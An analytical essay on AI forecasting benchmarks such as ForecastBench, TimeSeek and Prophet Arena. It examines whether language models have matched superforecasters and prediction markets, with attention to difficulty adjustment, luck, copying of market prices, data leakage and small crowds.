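Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, restricted the benchmark to events that haven't happened yet, which rules out leakage. A new round takes place every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, give this timetable:

1. Ten days before the deadline, the institute's software draws 500 questions from a large bank.
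2. On the day of the deadline, it publishes the questions, and entrants have 24 hours to submit a probability for each.
3. After two weeks, the institute starts scoring the forecasts as questions resolve.
4. After 50 days, the system joins the main leaderboard.

Half of the questions are *dataset questions*, which software writes by filling in templates with regularly updated data, such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of riots. One from September 2025 was about whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. Each dataset question can have up to eight deadlines, from a week to ten years away. The other half are *market questions*, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. An example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The overall score gives both halves equal weight.

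The 50-day wait exists because early rankings are unstable. A separate preliminary leaderboard shows results after about ten days, but only for dataset questions. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on this preliminary leaderboard, and some commentators took this as proof that AI had caught up. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that three of the four had dropped below the superforecasters by mid-April as more questions resolved.

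### Adjusting for difficulty

In the 2024 human round, 39 superforecasters spent nine days on 200 questions. Recent models have answered none of those questions, so the institute needs a way to tell whether a model did well or just had easier ones.

For dataset questions, it uses models that took part in more than one round. Here is an invented example with Brier scores:

| | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
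|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.12 | |
| Older model | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| New model | | 0.15 |

The superforecasters appear to be 0.03 better than the new model. But the older model, which answered both sets, did 0.04 worse on the 2026 questions. If its ability hasn't changed, those questions were 0.04 harder. Subtracting that 0.04 from the new model's score of 0.15 gives 0.11, which puts it 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters.

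The real calculation does this for all forecasters and questions at once. It treats the Brier score $b_{ij}$ of forecaster $i$ on question $j$ as the sum of a term for the forecaster, a term for the question's difficulty and noise:

$$b_{ij} = \alpha_i + \gamma_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The weak point is the assumption that the older model stayed equally good. If half of its decline happened because its knowledge was two years out of date, then the 2026 questions were only 0.02 harder, the new model's adjusted score is 0.13, and the superforecasters are ahead by 0.01.

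To limit this problem, the institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty once the model is more than a year past its training cutoff, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's code and data. No single model can therefore connect 2024 with 2026, so the comparison needs a chain of models, and each link adds some error. If each link had an independent standard error of 0.01, a chain of four would have a standard error of 0.02, as large as the lead that superforecasters held in late 2025.

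For market questions, the adjustment is simpler. The institute takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on the 57 market questions from their round that had resolved by August 2026, and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173.

This avoids the chain of aging models, but it assumes that beating the market by a given amount is equally hard on every question and in every year. Dominus found that it is easier on some questions than others. When the market's Brier score is higher by 0.10, the average forecaster's is higher by only about 0.07, so harder questions give forecasters a better adjusted score without more skill. But the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score by only about 0.0006. A change in the markets would be harder to detect. If prices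 have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by 0.02 is harder now than it was for the superforecasters.

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown results on a scale called the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as follows:

$$\text{Brier Index} = \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right) \times 100$$

A higher index is better, 100 is perfect, and always answering 50% earns 50. The index isn't the percentage of questions that a forecaster got right. Index values from different dates aren't comparable, because the institute adds the average difficulty of all market questions to date back into everyone's market score. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although they made no new forecasts.

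### Results from 2024 to 2026

The superforecasters had a clear lead in 2024. Their median forecast scored 0.096, against 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Karger and colleagues found that the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The model did only about as well as the median forecast from a survey of the general public, which scored 0.121.

The gap then shrank:

| Results published | Superforecasters | Best AI | Gap |
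|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2024 round | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.026 |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) | 0.020 |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 (Grok 4.20 preview and Cassi, tied) | 0.017 |

The scores in the last two rows include the difficulty adjustment, which is part of the reason why the human figure changes.

By October 2025 the public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd. But GPT-4.5's score is weak evidence of its own forecasting skill. On market questions, the institute had given it the market price from ten days before the deadline, and the model mostly repeated it. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and those prices. On 26 of 122 questions, its forecast exactly matched the market price.

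The two systems that tied in early 2026 worked differently. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that xAI gave Grok search tools and a programming environment, ran it eight times and averaged the forecasts. Cassi AI used several models and a more elaborate research process. When its forecast was far from the market price, it had a model review and possibly change the forecast. This step alone improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01.

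Progress was then faster than most people had expected. In March 2026 the institute projected, by extending a straight-line trend, that models would match superforecasters in May 2027. In a survey it published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030.

But on July 6 the superforecasters were only just in first place, with an overall index of 69.3. The company Lightning Rod (2026) reported that its own entry was fourth, with 67.7. The gap is roughly 0.010 in Brier score, and two other AI systems were closer to the superforecasters.

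Ten days later, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute tested whether the superforecasters were still significantly better than each leading system, and for several systems it could no longer show that they were. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

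A high p-value doesn't prove equality, as with the 0.26-point gap in FutureEval that Wilson reported. The values around 0.15 for the xAI and DeepMind systems are mild evidence that the superforecasters were still better. The evidence that a model matched the superforecasters is therefore strongest for Cassi.

Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these a better test of human-like judgment because many are about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up many figures. In April the superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by about 0.020 in Brier score. On August 10 Cassi led them by about 0.005, with an index of 76.6 to their 75.6.

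This reversal came from a new entry by Cassi. The entry's leaderboard name includes the date May 10, and an AI system first passed the superforecasters on June 29, 50 days later. So Cassi probably took the lead on the day its new system became eligible.

Cassi's lead of 0.005 is too small to mean much. The confidence intervals that Dominus calculated imply a standard error of about 0.009 for each side's score and about 0.012 for the difference between them, which is more than twice the lead.

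### The human round planned for fall 2026

The institute announced in July that superforecasters would make new forecasts in the fall. No results seem to have come out by early December. On November 19, Alexander, who had recently talked to people at the institute, still cited the July post as the evidence that AI had matched top humans on ForecastBench.

A new round would greatly improve the comparison, because people and current models could answer the same questions on the same day. It may still not produce a clear winner. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) compares pairs of the company's own AI forecasters on 1,810 shared questions, with a confidence interval of about ±0.003. With 200 shared questions, the size of the 2024 human round, the same noise per question would give about ±0.009. The interval would probably be wider still for people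 and models, because their forecasts differ more than those of two similar AI systems. A true difference of 0.005 could easily go undetected.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, the company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, is the most persistent critic of the parity claim. It has a commercial interest, but the institute had already conceded some of the company's points.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises the main objection, which is that steadily improving AI systems are being compared with people who stopped forecasting two years ago. The institute agrees that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. That makes the comparison less certain but doesn't necessarily bias it toward AI, because errors in the difficulty adjustment could favor either side.

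Good Judgment also argues that the 2024 round didn't show superforecasters at their best, because they had many questions, little time and hardly any opportunity to update their forecasts, and they didn't work in teams. The complaint about teams is overstated, since Karger and colleagues let participants read one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss every question from about halfway through the nine days. An average of eight people answered each question, whereas Good Judgment says it normally uses at least 16. Doubling the number of forecasters from eight usually helps only a little, but months of updating would matter more.

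A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* made the opposite complaint, that it is unfair to compare one model with the median of a group of superforecasters. This was reasonable in 2025, when the leading entry was a single model, GPT-4.5, but it applies less to Cassi and xAI, which both combine several forecasts. Neither objection changes the practical result that an automated system now does about as well as a small group of superforecasters working for nine days.

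Good Judgment also objects that too many of the questions are about data. Models can read a long series of figures quickly, and developers now know which sources and templates the institute uses. Even some market questions are about data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The institute accepts that models may have an advantage on dataset questions and planned to update them in the fall. But in 2024 the superforecasters did better on these questions than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scoring 0.118 against 0.138, so the models' later progress is real, though it may not extend to questions with less data.

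Finally, Good Judgment complains that the July announcement didn't mention copying. When a system's forecast is close to the market price, we can't tell whether the system copied the price or reached it independently. But the superforecasters saw the same ten-day-old prices, and some relied on them. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So copying doesn't make the comparison unfair to people, but a good score on market questions isn't evidence of independent skill. By Dominus's count, most entrants did worse than the price they were given.

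### Lucky winners and correlated bets

One respondent to the institute's February survey warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes this as one of several reasons why superforecasters expected AI to win early but didn't think the win would mean much. By August, 527 entries had at least 50 resolved market questions, and many were variants of the same system.

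Suppose twenty systems are all truly 0.010 worse than the superforecasters, and each one's measured score has a standard error of 0.009. If their luck is independent, the best of the twenty will on average appear about 0.007 better than the superforecasters, which is more than Cassi's lead. This example exaggerates the effect of luck, because real entrants use similar models and answer many of the same questions, so they tend to be lucky or unlucky together.

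Dominus argues that Cassi's result doesn't need a correction for the number of entrants, because the institute had singled it out three weeks before the analysis. I don't find this convincing, because the institute singled Cassi out for being in the lead, and the later analysis used much of the same data.

Other results make it unlikely that luck explains everything. Systems from several companies were close to the superforecasters, and 17 entries were above them in July on the preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions. The top three all came from one company, Torchcast, so these aren't 17 independent confirmations. Still, it would be odd for so many systems to do this well if AI in general were far behind, so luck explains a narrow lead over the superforecasters better than it explains approximate parity with them.

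Luck plays a larger role when many questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting 2025 US politics from 2023, when the presidential election looks like a coin toss. An entrant can pick a winner and base every other forecast on that candidate winning.

Suppose there are 100 questions, and each has a 90% chance of resolving Yes if candidate A wins but only 10% if candidate B does. An honest forecaster answers 50% to all of them. A gambler bets on A and answers 90%. These are their expected Brier scores:

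| | A wins | B wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gambler | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The gambler does much worse on average, as expected with a proper scoring rule. But half the time the gambler gets an excellent score and probably tops the leaderboard. If two entrants bet on opposite candidates, one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster. A model that is overconfident about one important event will make the same bet by accident.

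The example also shows that 100 questions can provide much less evidence than 100 independent questions would. The earlier formula for averaging forecasters also applies to averaging questions. If the errors on 250 questions have a correlation of just 0.05, their average is only as reliable as that of about 19 independent questions. Many ForecastBench questions, for example, are about stock prices, which often rise and fall together. Dominus's confidence intervals assume that questions are independent, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

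A new round starts every two weeks, so a system that scored well with a bold forecast about one event has to keep forecasting after that event is over. Its lead is more convincing if it lasts through many rounds with different news. Cassi's new system had been on the main leaderboard for only six weeks by August 10.

### How fresh are the questions?

All of ForecastBench's outcomes are unknown when entrants forecast, but many of its market questions are far from new. Karger and colleagues preferred heavily traded questions because these tend to be better written, so most already had an active crowd. The round of September 28, 2025, included a question with two days left, about military casualties between India and Pakistan from June 2 to September 30. Dominus found that half of all market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

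The institute's own plain models do much worse on market questions when they aren't given the price. On the same questions, their typical index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time. These models couldn't search for news, so the specialised systems would presumably do better on a question that had no crowd yet. The main leaderboard doesn't show how much better, because it gives a single score for market questions of all ages.

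Dataset questions are closer to fresh ones because software has just written them and there is usually no public forecast to copy. The institute reports that AI systems matched the superforecasters on these in May 2026, before they did so on market questions. This is ForecastBench's best evidence that models can forecast well without a crowd. However, every dataset question comes with a current value and usually a long history, which a model can use to estimate a base rate. A new question about whether a coalition government will collapse may have no such value or history.

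## Do models have their largest advantage while the crowd is still small?

A few studies split their results by a question's age, the time left before it resolves, or the number of people taking part. Most of them found that models do best against the crowd early on. It is less clear that crowd size is the reason, because none of these studies separates it from the other things that change while a question is open. FutureEval and ForecastBench don't show how the comparison between models and people changes as a crowd grows.

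### Five dates per question in a 2024 backtest

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) backtested a forecasting system at five dates in each question's life. The system used versions of GPT-4 that have long been superseded. At each date, it read news articles published up to then and combined six forecasts.

The researchers put most of the dates soon after opening, when questions tend to be most active. For a question scheduled to stay open for $T$ days, forecast number $k$ came this many days after the opening:

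$$(T-1)^{k/5}$$

The average question was open for about 70 days, so its five forecasts fell on roughly days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. The researchers based the schedule on the planned closing date because an early resolution date would have been evidence of a Yes.

On the questions that the researchers used to study the system's strengths, it had a small lead over the crowd on the first three dates and fell behind on the last two. On the separate test questions, it was behind early on as well:

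| Test questions | System's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All dates | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| First three dates | 0.186 | 0.162 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| First three dates, crowd between 30% and 70%, at least five relevant articles | 0.240 | 0.247 |

The system trailed by 0.024 on the first three dates, and the averages imply that the gap widened to roughly 0.04 on the last two. But the early lead didn't carry over to new questions.

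The system's lead over uncertain crowds also shrank. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system beat the crowd by a score of 0.199 to 0.246 on the first set of questions, but only by 0.238 to 0.240 on the test set, where neither did much better than a constant forecast of 50%. Halawi and colleagues describe the bottom row of the table as a significant win, by more than 1.5 standard errors. The usual minimum for significance is about two, and they acknowledge that their standard errors are probably too small.

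This backtest provides little evidence about very small crowds, because the researchers removed Manifold and Polymarket questions that had attracted few forecasts or little trading. At least 3.8% of the questions also revealed their answers. The system rarely gave probabilities close to zero, which would make it fall behind a crowd of any size over time. Once the evidence became decisive, the crowd moved to 2% or 3% and the system didn't. The researchers suspect that safety training had taught the models to hedge.

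### Twelve models against a two-day-old crowd

A live test from the same period, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), used only new questions. The researchers asked twelve models 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each model answered each question three times within 48 hours of its opening, and the researchers took the median of all the answers. They compared it with the Metaculus median at the end of the day the models answered, or at the end of the second day if the models had answered on the first. On 15 of the questions, Metaculus hadn't yet shown its users the crowd's forecast.

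In three months, 925 people made at least one forecast in the tournament, but the crowd on any one question after two days was presumably much smaller.

The models' median scored 0.20 and the human median scored 0.19, a difference that Schoenegger and colleagues found was not statistically significant (p = 0.850). This is weak evidence that the two were equal, because scores varied so much from question to question. The standard error of the difference was about 0.04, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a lead of about 0.07 for the models to a lead of about 0.09 for the crowd. With this much variation, it would take about 225 questions for a difference of 0.03 to reach two standard errors. The test also didn't pair the two sides' scores by question, although both had answered the same questions, and pairing them might have made the comparison more precise.

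The researchers added an equivalence test they hadn't planned in advance, which showed that the two sides were equal to within 0.081. That limit is very generous, because a crowd of 2 would count as equal to a crowd of 32, even though the larger crowd's Brier score was better by 0.057 in the Metaculus data described earlier.

GPT-4 scored 0.15, better than both the human crowd and the combined forecast of the twelve models, but the differences were not statistically significant. The best score among twelve models is also usually partly due to luck. The models also leaned toward Yes. Their average forecast was 57%, while 45% of the questions resolved Yes.

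In a second study, GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast the same questions and could then revise their answers after seeing the human median. The researchers waited until Metaculus had revealed the crowd's forecast and people had had time to react, so they generally used a later crowd forecast than the first study did. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. However, averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better than letting the models revise their own. The crowd's forecast evidently contained useful information by then, and the models didn't give it the right weight.

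Neither study shows whether models do best early on, because the first has no later comparison and the second used a different prompt as well as a different date.

### From opening to close on Kalshi

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) describe Prophet Arena, a live benchmark built on Kalshi markets that has each model forecast an event several times. Each new forecast comes halfway between the previous one and the market's close. If the first forecast comes eight days before the close, the next ones come four days, two days and one day before it.

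Several leading models had better Brier scores than the market when the event was still far off. Both improved as the event approached, but the market improved faster and overtook the models. Over all 1,367 events, excluding forecasts from the last three hours, GPT-5 and the market were about level, scoring 0.184 and 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006.

Prophet Arena was a live test, so leakage isn't a concern. But it gave models the current market price along with a summary of the news, so it doesn't measure how well they forecast without a crowd. Yang and colleagues also chose events partly for their popularity, so probably few of the markets were thinly traded.

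The mix of events probably exaggerates the market's late advantage. Sports made up 76% of the events, and some sports markets stay open during the game. A trader watching can react to a goal at once, while a model has to rely on the latest article.

Like Le's, these results are sorted by time before the close, not time since opening. An event added to the benchmark a few hours before it closed has no forecasts from days earlier, so the early and late groups contain partly different events.

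*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) came closer to testing fresh questions. Ten models with web search forecast the same 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and close, without being shown the market price. The first forecast came 1% of the way through each market's life, or about 21 hours after opening for the median market, which lasted 89 days.

They scored each model relative to the market price at the same moment:

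$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{model's Brier score}}{\text{market's Brier score}}$$

Zero means equal accuracy, and a positive number means that the model did better. These are the results for four of the ten models:

| Model | 1% of market's life | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.118 | −0.022 | −0.311 | −0.579 | −0.942 |
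| GPT-5.2 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.132 | −0.401 | −0.955 | −1.018 | −1.334 |

Four of the ten models beat the opening price. Only Claude was still ahead a quarter of the way through, and none was ahead from the halfway point on.

The late deficits look larger than they are because the measure divides by the market's own score, which gets very small near the close. If the market scored 0.20 at opening and 0.04 at the end, for example, Claude's opening lead and final deficit would both be about 0.033.

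Lee and colleagues also found that models did best when the market was uncertain, as in the 2024 backtest. Seven of the ten models beat the market when its price was between 40% and 60%, but all ten did much worse than the market when the price was below 10% or above 90%. When Claude's forecast differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points, the forecast was closer to the outcome in 81% of the cases where the market was uncertain, but only 20% of those where it was confident.

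A price near 50% on a new market can mean that traders have studied the question and can't decide, or that hardly anyone has traded. Manifold starts a market at 50% unless its creator chooses another number. When Douven compared models with Manifold's price at the same date, some markets had no bets yet, so the comparison used the creator's starting number as the crowd's forecast. Beating that number doesn't show that a model is better than people. Even so, Douven's models, which couldn't search the web, did clearly worse than Manifold's prices overall.

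A more serious problem is that leakage alone could produce TimeSeek's main result. TimeSeek required only that a market resolve after October 2025, the latest knowledge cutoff among its models. Some of the markets had been open for many months by then, and the longest ran for 337 days. A model forecasting from the opening day of such a market may have trained on months of later news. By the market's last day, traders have seen that news too, so the model no longer has an unfair advantage.

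When the markets opened, GPT-5.2 did slightly better without web search (+0.125) than with it (+0.085). Its lead is unlikely to come from search results published after the opening, but it could still come from the training data. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so leads of this size on 150 markets might be partly luck.

### How much weight a model earns as participation grows

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, sorted questions by participation. They asked how much a model can improve a forecast that a crowd or market has already made, which is different from asking whether the model is more accurate. If the crowd's forecast is $g$ and the model's is $f$, the combined forecast is:

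$$h = g + \lambda(f - g)$$

A weight $\lambda$ of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 replaces the crowd with it. With outcomes $y$ from past questions, the weight that gives the best Brier score is:

$$\lambda = -\frac{E[(f-g)(g-y)]}{E[(f-g)^2]}$$

The model's weight is positive if the crowd's forecast tends to be too low when the model's is higher and too high when the model's is lower. A model can meet this condition even if it is less accurate than the crowd.

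The main analysis by participation covers 4,454 resolved questions from Polymarket, Manifold, the forecasting platform INFER and ForecastBench's crowd questions. Four open-weight models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, answered them without web search and without seeing the crowd's forecast. Tiwari and colleagues then ranked the questions within each site by trading or by number of participants at the time of the forecast, and divided them into quarters:

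| Participation | Average weight on the models | Improvement in Brier score | 95% confidence interval for the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.202 | 0.0020 | 0.0012 to 0.0028 |
| Second quarter | 0.149 | 0.0013 | 0.0006 to 0.0020 |
| Third quarter | 0.083 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 to 0.0013 |
| Highest quarter | 0.029 | 0.0001 | −0.0003 to 0.0006 |

Suppose a crowd is at 60% and the models average 80%. The combined forecast is 64% with the weight from the lowest quarter and 60.6% with the weight from the highest quarter.

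The improvements are better evidence than the weights. The main method sets the weights from the site and date alone, so two questions on the same site and date get the same weight, however many people have forecast on them. Since the quarters rank questions within each site, the fall in weight from 0.202 to 0.029 must come largely from when the busy and quiet questions appeared. The improvements come from a simpler test that fits a separate weight for each quarter, using the earlier 80% of questions to find the weight and the later 20%, about 220 questions per quarter, to measure the improvement.

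The improvement is small even in the lowest quarter. The table shows that models can help correct a small crowd, but not that they beat it or could replace it. Across the study's full set of 4,974 questions, which also includes economic and other statistical series, the best single model scored 0.095, against 0.076 for the existing forecasts after a statistical correction.

Some of this improvement might not require a language model. The improvements in the table are relative to the crowd's uncorrected forecasts. If prices in thinly traded markets tend to be too extreme, moving them toward almost any moderate forecast will improve the score. Tiwari and colleagues account for this in their overall result by correcting the existing forecasts first, but they don't do so in the comparison by participation.

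The researchers also ran their full method on 1,173 later questions, starting in late February 2026. The Brier score improved by 0.00227, close to the 0.00254 in the original set, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.00040 to 0.00494. The test covered only 947 separate events, and the researchers estimate that they needed about 1,800. It also measured only the overall improvement, so the pattern by participation still needs to be tested on new questions.

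When the models were given the existing forecast before answering, their average score improved from 0.102 to 0.098, but the benefit of combining their forecasts with the existing one fell by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007, because their answers had moved closer to it. If you plan to combine a model's forecast with a crowd's, it is better to record the model's before giving it the crowd's, which is easy to do when a question has just opened.

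### Is the size of the crowd the reason?

A model's early advantage could simply reflect how inaccurate small crowds are. In the Metaculus data, a model that always scored 0.20 would beat a crowd of four, roughly tie with a crowd of eight and lose to a crowd of 32. Ye and colleagues found a somewhat similar pattern in Hindcast, where the scores of two small models barely changed over a market's life.

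If that is the explanation, a few good forecasters should be enough to remove the advantage. The FutureEval results fit this, since the best bots have roughly matched its ten Pros without taking a lead. So the skill of the early crowd matters as well as its size.

Questions that attract small crowds may also differ from those that attract large ones. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) points out that prediction markets get little trading except on prominent questions, because people trade on what already has their attention. Tiwari and colleagues adjusted for the site, the time left and how extreme the existing forecast was, but questions with small crowds may also be on more obscure topics or have clearer base rates. The 2024 backtest and TimeSeek avoid this problem by following the same questions over time. But as those questions aged, their crowds grew and more news came out, so these studies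 can't separate the effect of crowd size from the effect of news.

A thin market can also have a bad price even when its traders are well informed, because information can't move a price until somebody can afford to trade on it. In simulations, *The Market Is the Reward* found that making it easier to trade improved the market by 0.37 on the paper's measure when that change came first, while improving information first gained only 0.09. A model that beats a thinly traded price may therefore have no better information than the traders do.

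Similarly, traders may leave a wrong price uncorrected because the outcome is far away. Buying a contract for 70 cents when it is worth 75 gives an expected return of about 7%. That is excellent over a month, but over two years a savings account might pay more. Markets on distant outcomes aren't always inaccurate, though. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) notes that the Iowa Electronic Markets, a long-running set of small election markets, significantly outperformed polls more than 100 days before the vote.

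The model may also just be faster. It can read dozens of articles within minutes of a question's opening, while most people won't see the question until later. If that explains its lead, the lead would disappear once people had read the same articles. But speed can't fully explain how well models do on new questions, because the FutureEval bots nearly matched Pros who had three days to think.

The best models can probably beat the price of a market that has barely started trading. The evidence that they have a general advantage over small crowds is much weaker. The live tests either gave the models the price or had only 31 questions. The studies that hid the crowd's forecast and had more questions were backtests.

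### The missing comparison

Satopää and colleagues compared random crowds of different sizes on the same date, but didn't compare them with a language model. Researchers could do so by recruiting 80 people of similar skill to forecast independently on the day a question opens, then comparing the model with random groups of 5, 20 and all 80. A month later, they could repeat this with 80 new people and a new forecast from the same model. The model shouldn't see any human forecasts on either date.

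If the model's lead on the first day shrinks as the crowd grows, crowd size is responsible. A lead over crowds of the same size that shrinks between the first day and the thirtieth means that people have made better use of the month's news than the model has.

The test would need many questions. If the difference between the model's and the crowd's Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, it takes about 400 questions for a lead of 0.02 to reach two standard errors. Showing that the lead has changed by 0.02 between the two dates could take about 800, although following the same questions over time might reduce that number.

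## Do models know anything that a settled market price does not?

A model that is less accurate than a mature market can still be useful if its forecasts contain information that the price leaves out, because combining the two would be more accurate than using the price alone. Systems with good search tools probably add a little information to the prices of busy markets, while models without search seem to add almost none. Ordinary accuracy scores don't show whether a model adds information, because a model can score very well by repeating the price.

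### Good scores from copying

ForecastBench puts a market price in the prompt, and a model with search may find one in the news. In a backtest, the model's training data may also include articles that reported the odds at the time.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested copying the supplied crowd value unchanged on 200 ForecastBench market questions from late 2025. This scored 81.5 on the Brier Index, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.034. Murphy's own system, which also searched the web, scored 2.3 points higher. On the questions they had answered, xAI's entry scored 1.9 points lower than copying and Lightning Rod's 0.6 points lower. None of these differences was statistically significant, so a program with no forecasting ability would have scored about as well as some of the leading systems.

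How well copying the market price scores depends on the questions. Dominus calculated that copying would score 70.9 on the official leaderboard in August 2026, which covers more questions and ones that markets predicted less accurately. Three quarters of the 273 entries scored no higher. ForecastBench's own plain models typically scored 68.1 when given the price, so they would have done better by submitting it unchanged.

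Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, separated the effect of seeing the price from the effect of search. Their system comes from the hedge fund Bridgewater. Ten agents research each question separately, a supervisor runs more searches to settle their disagreements, and a final step moves the forecast away from 50%. These are the results of a backtest on 76 ForecastBench market questions:

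| What the forecast used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model with the price | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search | 0.085 |
| Model with search and the price | 0.075 |

When the model was given the market price but could not search, it adjusted the price and made the forecast less accurate. Its forecasts were more accurate than the price when it could search, even without being given the price.

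Leakage may have helped the system. In a sample of 502 search results, the researchers' checking model caught 16 leaks and missed 9. Removing everything it flagged barely changed the system's score on the full benchmark (0.1159 to 0.1161), but any leaks it missed were still there.

Without a market price or search, models forecast only a little better than the base rate. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the wording of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against about 0.216 for a constant forecast of the base rate. Three of the four had training cutoffs later than mid-2025, so they might have learned some of the outcomes, although the one with an earlier cutoff did best. The study didn't compare the models with market prices, so it doesn't show whether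 they had any information that traders lacked.

### A test for added information

To find out whether a model adds anything, you can take many resolved questions and look for the combination of price and model forecast that best predicts the outcomes. The usual method works with log-odds. If $m$ is the market price and $f$ is the model's forecast, the combined probability $P$ is:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + w_m\ln\frac{m}{1-m} + w_f\ln\frac{f}{1-f}$$

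The test is whether the model's weight, $w_f$, differs from zero by more than chance would explain. If it doesn't, there is no evidence that the model helps once you know the price.

Suppose the price is 0.60 and the model says 0.80. Their log-odds are 0.405 and 1.386. If past questions gave weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and $a$ is zero, the combined log-odds are:

$$0.8 \times 0.405 + 0.2 \times 1.386 \approx 0.60$$

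This is a probability of about 0.65, so the model's disagreement has moved the forecast up by five percentage points.

For a fair comparison, the price and the forecast should come from the same moment. The price also needs its own weight, $w_m$, because prices for distant events tend to be too close to 50%. If $w_m$ couldn't rise above 1 to correct this, a model could appear to add information just because its forecasts were further from 50% than the market's prices.

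The test works badly on models that nearly copy the price. If $m$ and $f$ are almost the same, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 predict the outcomes about as well as weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so the data can't show which are right. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) split its questions into random halves and ranked models by $w_f$ on each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score.

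Vaticinus Research therefore measured how much the fit improves when the model joins the price:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\left[\ln L(\text{price and model}) - \ln L(\text{price only})\right]$$

$L$ is the probability that the fitted formula gives to all $N$ outcomes together. Gains are on the same scale as Metaculus's head-to-head score before it is multiplied by 100, so a gain of 0.01 equals one point. Even a useless forecast improves the fit slightly by luck, by $1/(2N)$ on average. This average is 0.002 with 250 questions but 0.018 with 28, so an analyst has to subtract it before comparing models with people who answered far fewer questions.

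### The AIA Forecaster on busy markets

Alur and colleagues used a simpler version of the test, a weighted average like the one Tiwari and colleagues used to combine models with crowds. They applied it to the 76 ForecastBench questions and to 322 busier markets on politics, economics and technology, with forecasts on five dates per market:

| Questions | System alone | Price alone | Combined | Weight on the system (95% interval) |
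|---|---|---|---|---|
| 322 busy markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| 76 ForecastBench questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |

The top row is the best evidence that a model can add information missing from a busy market's price. The system was clearly less accurate than the price, but it received a third of the weight in the combined forecast and improved the combined score by about 0.005.

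The weight of 0.87 in the bottom row is less informative, though it looks more impressive, because the system was given the price on those questions. Its forecast already included the information in the price, so it makes sense that adding the price again didn't help.

The result for busy markets also has weaknesses. It comes from a backtest, and five forecasts on one market share a single outcome, so 1,610 forecasts provide much less evidence than 1,610 separate questions would. The set also contains only markets that resolved between April 2 and May 23, 2025. As in other backtests that include early resolutions, a system that leaned toward Yes could have received some weight without having better information.

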